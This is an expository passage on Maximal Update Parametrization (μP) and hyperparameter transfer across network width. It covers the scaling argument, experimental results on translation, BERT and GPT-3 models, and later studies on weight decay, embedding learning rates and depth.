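Infinite-width theory has had its clearest success with hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. A bad choice can ruin a training run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the largest models can typically be trained only once, so engineers cannot find the best settings by trial and error at full size. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

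*Tensor Programs V* (2022) first explains why simple copying fails with an example that doesn't involve networks. Take n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply their sum by a constant c. Suppose we choose c to minimise the average of some function of the result. The sum typically has size √n, so the best c depends on n. If we write c = α/√n, the problem approaches a fixed problem in α as n grows. If the best α is 2 when n = 100, it is still about 2 when n = 10,000, even though c has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. We can therefore copy α, but not c, from a small problem to a large one.

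For a network, the task is to find the right powers of the width. Consider a linear network with one input, one output and n hidden units, f(x) = (V₁U₁ + … + VₙUₙ)x. In the standard set-up, the input weights U start with variance 1 and the output weights V with variance 1/n. One training step with learning rate 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where the scalar θ depends on the example and the error.

The new output contains the term θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)x, which is about θnx, so it is 32 times larger at width 8,192 than at width 256. Dividing the learning rate by n stops this term from growing with width, but the change in the input weights then contributes only about θx/n, so the input layer almost stops learning. A wide network trained this way is in the lazy regime, and its hyperparameters do not transfer.

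The solution is a different learning rate for each layer. If the output weights start with variance 1/n² and have learning rate 1/n, while the input weights have learning rate n, both layers change the output by about θx at any width. This is a case of the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, which makes every layer learn as fast as it can without the outputs growing with width. It corresponds to the feature-learning limit.

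Different rules apply when engineers train transformers, the networks behind language models, with Adam. This optimiser makes the updates to all weights roughly equal in size. Under these rules, the learning rate of the hidden layers is proportional to 1/width, while the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, does not depend on width.

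Researchers first trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Between widths 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard set-up but stayed about the same under μP. They then tuned small models and copied the settings to much larger ones without further tuning. The table compares the results with those from conventional settings. Higher is better for BLEU, which scores translation quality, and lower is better for the loss.

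| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Conventional settings | Copied without μP | Copied with μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million | BLEU 35.00 | Training diverged | BLEU 35.33 |
| Translation model, 211 million | 15 million | Training diverged | Training diverged | BLEU 26.34 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Test loss 1.731 | Training diverged | Test loss 1.683 |
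| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Validation loss 2.03 | Not reported | Validation loss 1.98 |

For the translation models, the conventional result is the median of several searches that tuned the large model directly with the same amount of computation. For the smaller translation model, that budget allowed five trials at full size or 64 on the small model used for transfer. Transfer was also more reliable, as the lower quartile of 25 repeated searches was 35.27 with μP and 33.62 with direct tuning. For BERT-large and GPT-3, the conventional settings are published ones. Tuning for BERT-large took about as much computation as training it once, and tuning for GPT-3 took 7% of the computation used in its training run.

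The GPT-3 comparison is less controlled than the others. The baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the μP model ran at higher numerical precision to avoid numerical errors. These differences may explain part of the μP model's gain. It did better than the rerun baseline on most of the reported tasks and roughly matched a GPT-3 model twice its size. It did worse on one test of predicting the last word of a passage, with 74.7% accuracy against 77.1% when the prompt included several worked examples.

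The translation and BERT results are strong evidence of transfer, because the theory fixed the powers of the width in advance, and copying the same settings without them made training diverge. However, settings that control regularisation, such as weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), do not carry over, because the right amount also depends on how much data there is. The theory also covers only changes in width. *Tensor Programs V* reports transfer across depth, batch size and training time too, but only from experiments and only above certain minimum sizes, such as a width of about 256.

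Companies have adopted μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) reports that many language models with published training recipes use variants of μP, that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest that it used μP.

### Does μP work for the reason its theory gives?

The hyperparameter transfer in *Tensor Programs V* is useful only if the best hyperparameters stabilise at a small width while the network's performance keeps improving with width. Otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. Infinite-width theory doesn't explain why the best hyperparameters stabilise so much sooner than performance does. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that a few statistics of the network's matrices stabilise quickly under μP and approximately determine the best hyperparameters.

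*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists three assumptions in the derivation of μP that fail in practice. They are that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width goes to infinity, that the amount of data stays fixed, and that weight updates align fully with the inputs of their layer. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) notes that modern models train for many more steps than they have units of width. BERT-large, for example, is 1,024 units wide and was trained for a million steps.

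Kosson and colleagues tested the alignment assumption directly while training language models. An update changes a layer's output most if it points in the same direction as the layer's inputs. The starting weights are random, so their alignment with the inputs is only about 1/√width. If updates are fully aligned, a given relative change in the weights has a larger effect in a wider layer, so the relative change must shrink as 1/√width to keep the effect constant. μP's learning rates produce exactly this scaling, which makes the relative change a quarter as large in a layer 16 times as wide.

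In the experiments, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. The ratio of the two alignments soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, relative changes in the weights should have been the same size for narrow and wide networks, and μP's prescription was wrong.

Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay corrects the error by shrinking the weights at each step. Once this shrinkage balances the weights' growth, the relative size of each update is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a layer 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, relative updates are a quarter as large, as in the theory, but the learning rate transfers poorly. It transfers well when λ is multiplied by 16, which makes relative updates independent of width. For most of training, then, the version with good transfer contradicts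 the theory. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's scaling acts mainly as a form of warm-up, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it, and that stronger explicit warm-up schedules can largely replace it.

Kalra and Barkeshli tested which parts of μP matter. Their baseline had a learning rate proportional to 1/width in every layer, with weight decay scaled to compensate, so it included the correction that Kosson and colleagues identified. It differed from μP in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the initial size of the output weights, the learning rate of the normalisation layers, and the scaling of attention scores. They tested all 16 combinations. Making the embedding layer's learning rate independent of width let the baseline transfer nearly as well as μP. Reducing that learning rate in μP brought back the baseline's instabilities.

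The effect of the embedding layer fits the original reasoning. A hidden unit sums contributions from every unit in the layer below, so its learning rate must shrink as the width grows. The embedding layer looks up one row of a table for each word without summing over units, so shrinking its learning rate slows its learning unnecessarily. This part of the mechanism operates in real language models, whereas the alignment assumption fails soon after training starts. Researchers could not establish this from the accurate predictions alone, and had to measure inside the networks and relax each assumption.

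Changing a network's depth tests the theory outside its scope. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned the learning rate on a small image model with 12 layers and applied it to larger models on ImageNet. μP performed as well as the paper's own method on three models of similar depth but worse on a substantially deeper one, apparently because the steps were too large for the deep part of the network. The paper's own method also has no correction for depth, but it worked on the deeper model. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* extends μP to mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many sub-networks. Its rules assume a fixed number of experts, but the paper cites experiments suggesting that hyperparameters may also transfer across depth and the number of experts.
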